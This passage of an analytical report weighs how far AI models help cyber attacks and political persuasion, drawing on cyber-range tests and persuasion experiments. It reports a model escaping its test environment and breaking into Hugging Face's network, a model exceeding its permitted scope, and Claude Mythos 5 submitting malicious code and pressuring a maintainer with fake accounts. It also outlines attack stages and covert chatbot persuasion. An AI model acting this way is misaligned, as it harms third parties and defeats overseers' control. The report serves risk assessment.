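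In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) show that multiplying estimates for each stage of an attack can give a very different result from testing the whole attack. Multiplying their estimates for an attack on a company's network gave an 8.4% chance of completing it. But Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, completed the whole attack in six of ten attempts when the British government's AI institute tested it on a simulated network.

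Anterola and colleagues treat both figures as estimates of the same quantity and leave the sevenfold difference as an open question. They neglected correlation between stages, which could explain some of it. The stage estimates may also have been too low for that model, or the simulated network may have been easier than a real one, and ten attempts is a small sample. A safe test of the whole chain is worth running where one exists, even if every step already has a score.

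The order of the steps matters too. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) found in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that the steps AI carries out at work tend to sit next to each other, and that AI does less of a job when the steps suited to it are scattered. This is probably because each handover takes time, since someone has to explain the task to the model and check the result. AI can therefore help one plan more than another with the same share of text-only steps, depending on how often the work passes between the model and a person.

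### Ladders and gates

CSIS describes the distance between an actor and a harm as a ladder leading up to a gate. The gate is the point at which the harm becomes feasible for that actor, and its height represents difficulty, not the severity of the harm. The rungs are whatever helps the actor reach the gate, including expertise, money, materials, staff, authority and a means of distribution. Every actor starts with some rungs and a model may add others, but the gap that remains matters as much as what the model added.

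The party example shows why the same model can matter a great deal to one actor and hardly at all to another. In the table below, the student stands in for a novice, a touring sound crew for an expert, and the city's events office for a state. The crew has the equipment but does not know the local language or rules. As before, the other steps are certain to succeed.

| Actor | Written steps, without and with the model | Getting the speakers into place | Whole plan, without and with the model |
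|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.5 → 0.95 | 0.1 | 0.05 → 0.095 |
| Touring sound crew | 0.3 → 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.27 → 0.86 |
| City events office | 0.95 → 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.90 → 0.90 |

The steps and the share of text are the same in every row. The student writes far better with the model but still has no speakers. The crew lacked only what the model supplies, so its chance of success roughly triples. The events office gains nothing because it already has staff to do the writing and the authority to approve its own event.

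Some states could gain more from AI. CSIS cites an argument by David Allison and Stephen Herzog that AI could lower barriers of technical and tacit knowledge for states that already have nuclear scientists, industry or civilian reactors. If a state lacks only one piece of expertise, AI that supplies it may remove the bottleneck.

CSIS also recommends asking whether the same capability helps defenders. A model that makes invitations easier to write could also help the council search public posts for unlicensed parties, which would make the wardens harder to avoid.

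Assuming the same actor in every domain distorts any ranking of threats. Almost anything with a difficult physical step looks safe if the actor is always a novice, and models seem to add little anywhere if the actor is always a state. The error is visible when analysts never specify the actor, or specify one at the start and never reconsider the choice.

A lone fraudster and a trained virologist start out able to complete very different steps, so the analysis of each domain should identify the actors who might realistically attempt the harm and make a separate estimate for each. For cyber attacks, Murray and colleagues use a five-level scale from RAND that runs from amateur hackers to the most capable states, and they exclude unrealistic pairings such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence target.

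## Assessing cyber offence

This section uses the earlier example of a criminal without programming skills who extorts money from a hospital by locking its files. The example is enough for a first assessment of cyber offence because a spy or a saboteur goes through most of the same steps. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a report by a large contractor to the American government, divides an intrusion into seven broad stages. The table below merges two of them and adds two more that extortion requires.

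| Stage | What the intruder works with | Label | What would change the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn about the target | Public records and replies from its machines | Text | The facts are visible only on site |
| Get in | Code, logins or written messages to staff | Text | Staff act only on a phone call, or the network has no outside connection |
| Keep a foothold | Commands and settings | Text | The hospital disconnects the machine, so somebody has to visit it |
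| Gain wider permissions | Files, logs and account records | Text | Permission depends on a physical key or a fingerprint |
| Move to other machines | Commands | Text | The important machines are not on the network |
| Copy or lock the files | Files and commands | Text | The harm lies in damaged equipment rather than lost data |
| Demand a ransom | Messages | Text | The hospital insists on speaking to somebody |
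| Receive the money | An account that nobody freezes | Access | Unlikely to change, since some person or service has to hold the account |

Seven of the eight steps need only text because administrators run most networks by typing commands and reading logs, and intruders use the same text interface.

Three kinds of attack need more than text. Some organisations keep their most sensitive machines off every network, so an intruder needs physical access to the building or help from somebody who has it. Voice deception, such as impersonating an employee on the phone, requires audio and quick replies. Industrial equipment is a mixed case. A pump or turbine may accept typed commands, but whether a command does damage depends on the machinery, and an attacker may need similar machinery to rehearse on. *Cyber chief*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in November 2026, forecasts AI-powered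 attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

These exceptions slow an attacker less if it can choose among many targets. An extortionist who doesn't care which hospital pays can skip any hospital that would require a visit or a phone call. A state that wants to disable one particular power station can't switch to an easier target, so a single physical step may stop it.

### How long a task models can complete

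The best measurements of the text steps come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body whose simulated network the previous section mentioned. AISI gives models small, self-contained problems that each require finding and exploiting a weakness in a system. It uses the results to estimate a time horizon, which is the length of task that models can complete half the time. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that this horizon grew from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. It doubled about every eight months, which AISI regarded as an upper bound on the doubling time.

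AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a post from May 2026, explains the method and revises the figure. AISI assigned each task the time a cyber expert would need, timing experts on just over a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It calculated each model's 80% horizon, the length of task at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. This is a stricter standard than METR's usual 50%. If success rates fall with task length as steeply as METR found for software, an 80% horizon is about a fifth as long as a 50% horizon, so a model that completes five-hour tasks half the time would complete one-hour tasks 80% of the time.

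AISI also limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) so that it could compare old and new models. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

In February 2026 AISI estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate it grows 5.9-fold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold under the earlier estimate of eight months. The new estimate rests on few models, but it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one of them was left out.

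The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports a separate study with similar findings. Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, applied METR's method with the help of ten security professionals and found that AI's offensive cyber capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024.

Hacking has not improved unusually fast for a text-based skill. AISI calculated from METR's data that time horizons for general software work had doubled every 4.2 months over the same period, slightly faster than its own figure for cyber. Much of a model's hacking skill probably comes from general coding ability, so a developer would have trouble training a model that programs well but hacks poorly. Both kinds of work are also easy to check, which could explain this pace just as well as their being text-based does.

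AISI then ran out of tasks hard enough to measure new models. It had only six that take experts eight hours or more, the longest of them 12 hours, and few human timings for those six. Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI lifted the token limit. Both models were well above the 4.7-month trend, but AISI could not tell how far above, or whether a faster trend had begun.

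### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI builds cyber ranges to test whether a model can carry out a whole intrusion, which a series of short problems does not show. These are simulated networks in which the model has to plan and complete a long attack by itself. "The Last Ones" imitates a company network of about 20 machines. An attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that an expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete them. A second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

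AISI published its results in May. Mythos Preview completed the range "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and "Cooling Tower" in three of ten. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten. The attack in "The Last Ones" has 32 steps, so a model can succeed as often as Mythos Preview did only if it rarely makes a mistake that it can't repair.

These results came from a newer version of Mythos Preview than the one AISI had tested in April, which had never completed "Cooling Tower". A capability can arrive between two versions of a model with the same name, which makes it harder to tell when it arrived. Success on "Cooling Tower" is also weak evidence of how a model would perform against real industrial equipment, because even the machinery in a simulation responds to text.

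Both ranges were easier to attack than a well-run company network. They had no staff watching for intruders, no defensive software, and no penalty for a model that set off an alarm. The model also started inside the network, so the ranges did not test the second row of the table.

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with advice from the NCSC and the security firm SpecterOps. It represents a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its security controls are stronger than those of the earlier ranges, and unlike them it has no weakness planted for a model to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, never solved it.

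The newer model was also much cheaper to run. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median of 15.4 hours and $168 per run. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 11, with a median of 42.6 hours and $429. A model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed in 12 of 12 runs about one time in 20, so the newer model may still fail sometimes. But an attacker could afford many failures, since a hundred attempts at $168 each would cost less than $17,000.

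How the models succeeded may matter more than their score. AISI gave them only an objective. They formed hypotheses about the systems, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges. It concluded that the results supported OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" for cyber capability, the top level in the company's safety framework.

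Zero Energy also has limits, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists several. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The range had automated protection, but no human or AI responded to alerts, and one standard Windows protection was off for technical reasons. The network was small and had no cloud services, which is unusual today. A configuration error also gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended.

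Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that the models had no logins but in effect started with a foothold. AISI plans to test outside and inside starts separately in the next version. It also calls the present results a floor, since a larger budget, better software around the model or a human partner could improve them. It did not measure how much the models would help such a partner, so the test is evidence about autonomy, not uplift.

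Two other tests remove some of these limits. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* describes one in which Booz Allen scored models on actions that the network's logs confirmed, not on the models' own reports. When the models had no login, Claude Mythos broke in from outside and took control of the network, while every other model failed. A change in the surrounding software later altered the ranking, but the result shows that at least one model could gain the initial access that AISI's ranges had supplied.

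The other test used real software and hardware with no planted weaknesses. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for cyber risks, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". These results are weaker than the perfect score on Zero Energy, and they suggest that well-tested products still resist the best models most of the time.

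None of these tests included a skilled defender who reacts to the attack. Evading one still means reading logs and typing commands, so the label would stay "text", because it describes what a step requires, not how hard someone is trying to prevent it. That opposition is probably the main obstacle for an attacker using a current model against a well-defended target, and nobody has published a good measurement of it.

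Some offensive research involves no network or defender. HAWK, a method for digital signatures (codes that prove who sent a message), was a candidate for an American standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and experts had examined it for two years. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Mythos Preview and one researcher found an attack that effectively halves its key strength. The model worked for 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000. Each additional bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64 reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴.

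Everything in that project, from the published design to the finished attack, consisted of symbols. The attack harmed nobody because HAWK was not yet in use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude* (September 2026).

### Attacks on real systems

The first large case outside a test came before models could complete any of AISI's ranges. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed what Booz Allen calls the first large-scale cyber espionage campaign that AI conducted almost entirely. Anthropic attributed it to a Chinese state-backed group, which had used Claude against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at a handful of important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting logins that did not work.

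Anthropic's models of that period were reliable only on short tasks, as Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon shows. The campaign could still succeed because its organisers divided the work into pieces and used their own judgement to connect them. A model can therefore help cause harm before it can do the whole job alone, at least when the attackers are already skilled. The state group also had the accounts, money and staff that the hospital's extortionist lacks.

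In July 2026 an OpenAI model under test found previously unknown flaws, escaped its test environment and broke into the working network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There was no human attacker. METR traced the behaviour to agents that had been given an impossible task, looked for a way out and ended up cooperating on an unauthorised message board.

OpenAI then built a test of whether a model goes beyond its permitted scope when its task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in public use, did so in 48.2% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. Astra is better at hacking than Sol, so a more capable model can be less likely to hack without permission. Astra's result is some reassurance, but it might still exceed its scope in situations unlike the test.

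AISI had its own incident that month. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) describes how Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, during a test with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says no harm resulted. In later replays, the model attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person, although it often described such an attack as harmful when asked about it separately. The model's attempt to get past a human reviewer in writing shows that an intrusion can depend on persuasion as well as code.

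Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports similar incidents that summer, in which models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed logins. In each case the testers had supplied what a criminal would have had to arrange, including the computers, the connection and the model without its safeguards. But the simple methods suggest that many real systems are easier to enter than Zero Energy.

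Deliberate attacks became more common later in the year. In September, Martin noted that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that by 24 November the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers ran agent software that security professionals had written for authorised testing, using cheap open models or commercial ones reached through illegally resold access.

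The NCSC found that none of the weaknesses the agents exploited were new. The agents worked faster and searched more thoroughly than people, at little cost, but they were noisy, which made them easy to detect. Good basic security could have prevented nearly everything the NCSC had seen. So the increase comes more from the number of attempts than from the inventiveness AISI observed in its cyber range.

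### How soon everyone gets the same skills

OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor how people use their models, refuse dangerous requests and close accounts. Developers lose these controls when they release an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters and run it privately. Users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the copies. For criminals, the date an open-weight model acquires a skill may therefore matter more than the date the best closed model did.

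In July 2026, AISI measured how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. On short tasks, GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On the cyber ranges, it got only as far as Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of seven months. Open models released between January and September 2025 lagged by six to ten months. AISI puts less weight on the seven-month figure because it has few ranges and can't tell whether GLM-5.2 got stuck for lack of hacking skill or lost track of a long task.

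Safeguards barely hindered the tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, occasionally refused a task but did it when AISI tried again. Long runs on a range were also affordable, costing about $85 each with either of the two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model also did worse on the ranges.

When the best models are improving quickly, a model that is only months behind can be much less skilled. In a British and American test from July, Kimi K3, an open model by the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 32.2%, while the top American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

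Its successor, K3.1 Pro, was released in October, with open weights following in November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched an Anthropic model from June on three new ranges with stronger security than the old ones. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range. AISI concluded that the gap had stayed about the same while the skill available to everyone had risen.

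If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, would appear between March and June 2027. It could take longer if the recent jumps depended on computing power that open developers lack, but defenders would be unwise to plan on more than about half a year.

### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders can use the same skills as attackers to find weaknesses, and can then repair them. They also have an advantage over attackers because they can read their own code and settings and they get the most capable closed models first. HAWK is the clearest success for defenders, since the flaw was found before anyone relied on the design.

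Software makers are already repairing far more flaws. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), the head of the NCSC says that large technology companies now fix hundreds of weaknesses in a single update, and that the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had received more than a thousand fixes in one month. National CIO Review's *AI Just Surpassed Every Cybersecurity Benchmark Experts Were Tracking* reports that AI-assisted testing at the security company Palo Alto Networks found 75 security issues in more than 130 products, well above its usual monthly rate.

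Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, nevertheless expects attackers to gain more than defenders in the short term. He cites the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attack is a technical problem and defence a political one. An attacker can let an agent act freely and accept that it will sometimes break things, but a hospital can't do that on the network that runs its wards. Chismon also considers autonomous defence systems too immature to rely on.

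The step labels help explain the imbalance. Finding a flaw and writing the repair are both text, so models speed up both. Installing the repair takes access, because somebody with authority has to approve the change, test it against old equipment and perhaps take a machine out of service. Suppose a hospital once needed 10 days to obtain a repair and 20 to install it. If models cut the first step to one day, the total falls only from 30 days to 21. An attacker who needed 25 days to turn the same flaw into a working attack once had five days to use it before the repair was installed. If models cut those 25 days to three, the attacker now has 18 days.

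## Assessing persuasion

Persuasive text does nothing unless somebody chooses to read it, whereas an intruder's commands act on a server as soon as the intruder connects. Suppose a group with money for computing but no public following wants to swing a close national referendum, using chatbots that pose as ordinary citizens. It has to complete five steps.

| Step | Label | What would change the label |
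|---|---|---|
| Decide whom to approach and what to argue | Text | The group can learn voters' opinions only by meeting them |
| Get a message in front of them | Access | The group gains a large following, or controls a chatbot that voters already use |
| Keep them in the conversation | Access | Voters raise the subject themselves |
| Change their minds | Text | Voters will talk only by phone or in person |
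| Reach them again before the effect fades | Access | The vote takes place within days |

Changing somebody's mind in a typed conversation is text-native. Finding an audience depends on access, because the group needs accounts that platforms don't block and people who are willing to reply. Keeping the audience's attention depends partly on writing well, but "access" still seems the better label because nearly all the evidence comes from people whom researchers paid to stay.

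*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) uses an older distinction from political science between receiving a message and accepting it, both of which persuasion requires. The effect on a population is roughly the share of people reached multiplied by the average effect on them. If a conversation moves people by an average of 10 points and 2% of voters have one, average opinion among all voters moves by 0.2 points.

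### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the conversation itself. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a typed conversation with an AI model or a human persuader without being told which, and then rated the proposal again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. A control group discussed a non-political topic with a model, and the effects below are differences from that group.

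| Human persuaders | Who they were | Effect on opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Staff of a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Semifinalists or better at major competitions, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
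| Coached debaters | 43 of the same debaters, after practice against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had several advantages. They chose the policies by vote, spent about eight paid hours on research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 as well as a bonus for each conversation. During the coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards, they wrote more and cited more facts, but the gain in persuasiveness was too small to distinguish from chance. None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments had an estimated effect above AI's average, though the best came within four points of it.

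The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, and the model increased it by 21.3 pence. The difference is large, but the sum was small and participants had only just received it from the researchers.

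Most of the effect on opinion wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that 36% to 42% of the effect of a conversation with GPT-4o remained after one month. If the effect kept shrinking by three fifths every month, only about 1% would be left after five months. About a seventh of AI's effect remained after five months, so the fading probably slows down, though the one-month and five-month estimates come from different models and participants. A group that talks to voters in spring would still lose most of its effect on them by an autumn vote.

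### Why AI won

AI replies averaged 294 words and began in under a second, while the human debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Over a whole conversation, AI wrote roughly 1,900 words, compared with about 280 for a coached debater.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether this difference mattered by making some of the models write at a debater's length and speed. The constrained models averaged 55 words every 92 seconds, and their lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points. These conversations had as many turns as the unconstrained ones, so the AI's original lead did not come simply from keeping people talking.

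The constraint also reduced the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Participants' ratings of argument strength and of how much they had learned fell about twice as far as their ratings of how much they had enjoyed the conversation or felt understood. Across all groups of persuaders, human and AI, the average number of claims closely predicted the effect on opinion, and predicted it better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were largely unable to tell which claims were false.

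The 2025 experiments, with 76,977 participants and 19 models, also support this. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points, and instructing models to provide facts worked better than instructing them to tell stories or appeal to moral values. Adapting the argument to the individual added less than half a point. At 0.3 points per claim, the constrained models would have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but they lost only 4.2. The first few claims in a conversation therefore probably add more persuasive effect per claim than later ones.

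The number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies a total of four or five. The constrained models made more than twice as many claims but were no more persuasive. Either each of the debaters' claims was more persuasive, or the debaters had some other strength that the models lacked.

Work on conspiracy theories also suggests that length matters less than having the right facts. In *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), people described a conspiracy theory they believed and a model argued against it. The model was no less persuasive when its replies were half as long, or when it sent one tailored message instead of holding a conversation. It became substantially less persuasive only when told to persuade without evidence. This is compatible with the debater experiment, where the constraint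 shortened replies by four fifths and also delayed them. A few facts may be enough to answer someone who gives two reasons for believing a theory, whereas an argument about policy can draw on many considerations.

The value of facts also varies between models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, gave models from four companies the fact-heavy instructions that had worked best in 2025. The instructions made Claude and Grok more persuasive but GPT considerably less so.

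Facts matter even less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. In the larger experiment, a conversation raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. Supplying facts about the issue was the least effective of eight strategies, at 16.2 points, and a mixture of all the strategies was the most effective, at 23.7. The strategies that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures.

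Persuasion did not obviously lag behind hacking, as it should have if ease of checking mattered more than text. The models that Chen and colleagues tested in 2025 were about as persuasive as campaign advertisements. By that August, newer models were more persuasive than the advertisements. On an immigration question, chatbots raised support by 20 points, compared with 13.5 for a short campaign video. The contest with debaters began in October 2025, months before a model completed AISI's simulated company network.

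Beating a debater and breaking into a network are different standards, so the dates give only rough support to the text explanation. General training on text gives a model wide knowledge and fast writing, so it can become persuasive without practising on people, which helps explain the dates. Training for persuasion helped some models more than others. In 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a separate model on 56,283 conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and used it to choose among candidate replies. This raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, but added only about 0.6 points on average for leading commercial models.

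### Would AI also win by speaking?

In a spoken conversation, AI can't deliver 300 words in a second. Suppose that both persuaders speak at 150 words a minute and that each talks for half of a 14-minute conversation with the person they want to persuade. Each then says about 1,050 words, which is nearly four times what the debater types in a text conversation and little more than half what AI writes in one. If volume explains AI's lead, its lead over a skilled speaker should be close to zero in speech, and a model that writes long replies should be less persuasive by voice than in text.

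The results from the constrained models don't confirm the first prediction, because those models did not speak. The constraint slowed AI to about 36 words a minute, but the debaters, who normally compete by speaking, still had to type. They could have spoken at about four times that rate. Participants could also reread every message, and nobody could interrupt or use tone of voice. The platform stopped the debaters from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply, so part of AI's lead in text may depend on rules that a real campaigner would not face.

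The person being persuaded also behaves differently in speech. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2026) reports that people interviewed by AI gave longer and faster answers when they spoke than when they typed, though the two set-ups differed in other ways. Somebody who talks more leaves a persuader less time but reveals more about which arguments might work. A human speaker may also benefit from rapport, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite recent research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

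Few studies of speaking AI compare interfaces. The largest that does is *Whale You Go Green?* (Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn, October 2026). It assigned 576 Americans to a text chatbot, one of four spoken avatars, or no conversation, then had them choose between products with more and less packaging. The avatars were a beluga whale, likenesses of Greta Thunberg and Emma Watson, and an unnamed woman.

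The avatar of the unnamed woman allows the fairest comparison with the chatbot, because the two had parallel instructions and the same facts. People who talked to this avatar chose, on average, 0.4 more low-packaging products out of four than people who used the chatbot, who chose no more than people who had no conversation. This does not necessarily contradict the prediction that AI is less persuasive by voice, because both versions were told to keep their turns short and to give figures mostly on request, so the chatbot could not persuade people by giving them more information.

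The avatar added a face, a voice and spoken exchange together, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The advantage was also limited. The unnamed avatar and the chatbot had similar effects on environmental attitudes, and none of the conversations made people more willing to donate or to share climate information.

*Future You* (Albrecht, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) also compared interfaces, by having 92 people talk to an AI version of their older self by text, voice or avatar, or to a neutral control. All three formats strengthened people's sense of connection to their future selves, with no significant difference between them. But with 23 people in each group, the experiment could not reliably detect differences smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, which is a very large effect in research on persuasion. Feeling closer to one's future self is also different from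 changing one's mind about a policy.

*The Sound of Persuasion*, from Brigham Young University, is the largest study of spoken AI persuasion. It describes 4,300 phone conversations in which AI agents, each randomly given a male or female voice, tried to change people's political views. The voice's gender made no difference overall, though female voices were less persuasive when they took positions at odds with gender stereotypes. The study had no text group, so it doesn't compare speech with text. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, found that GPT-5 could persuade people in both text and audio. But they measured this in separate groups of 32 and 24 people and showed the audio group a transcript, so their results can't show which is more persuasive.

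None of these studies compares a speaking AI with a speaking human expert, so AI's lead over experts has been shown only in typed conversation. A proper test would have both AI and human experts persuade people by text and by speech, let each talk at its natural pace, and count the claims each makes.

### The limits of reach

All the large effects so far were measured in people who had agreed to a conversation, usually for money. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that most research on AI persuasion relies on such enforced exposure. Outside an experiment, people may not start the conversation, and they can leave when it bores them.

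In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. They built an assistant with web search, voice and file uploads, and gave 3,160 people four weeks to get used to it. For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant had secret instructions to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted naturally. Another group kept the ordinary assistant and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

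Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about a $1,500 monthly payment, the open conversation shifted answers by 21 percentage points and covert persuasion shifted them by 1, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Basic income rarely came up in conversations with the assistant. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the subject, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news and suggested economic questions on the home page. By the end, 40% had still never encountered it, and it had come up in about 3.4% of conversations. The researchers had chosen basic income because it connects to everyday talk about work and money. Abortion, by comparison, came up in 0.04% of conversations.

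Limited reach only partly explains why the covert instructions persuaded people less than the open conversation did. The instructions raised the share of people who heard the intended argument at least once by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that increase gives about 0.07 standard deviations for each person reached, only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Covert mentions were short, with a median of 54 words in the sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People whose habits gave the assistant more openings heard more arguments but did not change their minds more.

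The models could be more persuasive than this. In a separate experiment, both models behind the assistant changed opinions on basic income by more than half a standard deviation when they argued openly. Although the assistant was restrained, users in the covert group were still slightly more likely to call it biased and slightly less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that a company would have to argue more openly to have much effect, which would make the persuasion easier for customers, regulators and outside auditors to notice.

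They also expect smaller effects on more divisive issues, where opinions are firmer. The people most likely to discuss politics with a chatbot are probably the most politically engaged, who are the hardest to persuade. They cite Anthropic figures that put elections or voting at about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, and requests for advice on how to vote at about 0.01%.

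### Ways around the bottleneck

These findings apply most directly to a company that already has an audience but needs to hide its purpose. The experiment may underestimate how much even that kind of company could persuade people if it were determined. The instructions were deliberately mild, nobody had trained the models to persuade, and participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. Velez and colleagues accept these points and add that even the small effect they found could matter in a close election. People may also bring more political questions to chatbots as they rely on them for other things.

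The referendum group has the opposite problem. It can argue as forcefully as it likes, but it has to find people to talk to. If each conversation moved support by 21 points, the group would need to reach about 5% of voters to move the result by one point. In an electorate of 30 million, that is about 1.4 million people, each willing to talk to a stranger for several minutes. The number rises if the conversations happen months before the vote.

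Money can buy some of that attention. Chen and colleagues estimated in 2025 that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning, though they found it hard to expose enough people to the chatbots. At the chatbot prices, persuading 1% of 30 million voters would cost about $14 million to $22 million. Many campaigns already use text messages, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI to hold two-way conversations. Platforms can require users to prove their identity, which would hinder a group that relies on fake citizens more than it would hinder a registered party.

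A campaign can also try to get existing supporters to act instead of converting opponents. In the petition experiments, AI changed attitudes mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but it affected signing mainly among those who already did. Existing supporters are easier to reach than opponents because they are on mailing lists and have a reason to reply. The studies of basic income and British policies measured opinions, so they would miss this kind of influence.

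Reach matters even less when people come to an assistant with a decision to make. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose among five books, some sponsored. Random choice would have produced a sponsored book 20% of the time. People chose one 22% of the time in the least persuasive condition and 61% of the time when a chat assistant actively promoted the sponsored books. The assistant could promote them immediately because users had asked for help choosing a book. A person who asks a chatbot how to vote is in a similar position, although few do so yet.

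Finally, some harms require persuading only one person. Someone who wants an official to approve a contract, or an engineer to accept malicious code, can often find that person's email address. Claude Mythos 5 tried something similar when it created fake accounts to pressure a software maintainer. Conversational scams also need only a few victims. Targets of these attacks may have more reason to be suspicious than survey participants do, and the experiments on policies and petitions do not measure how well AI overcomes that suspicion.

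## Assessing biological protocol design

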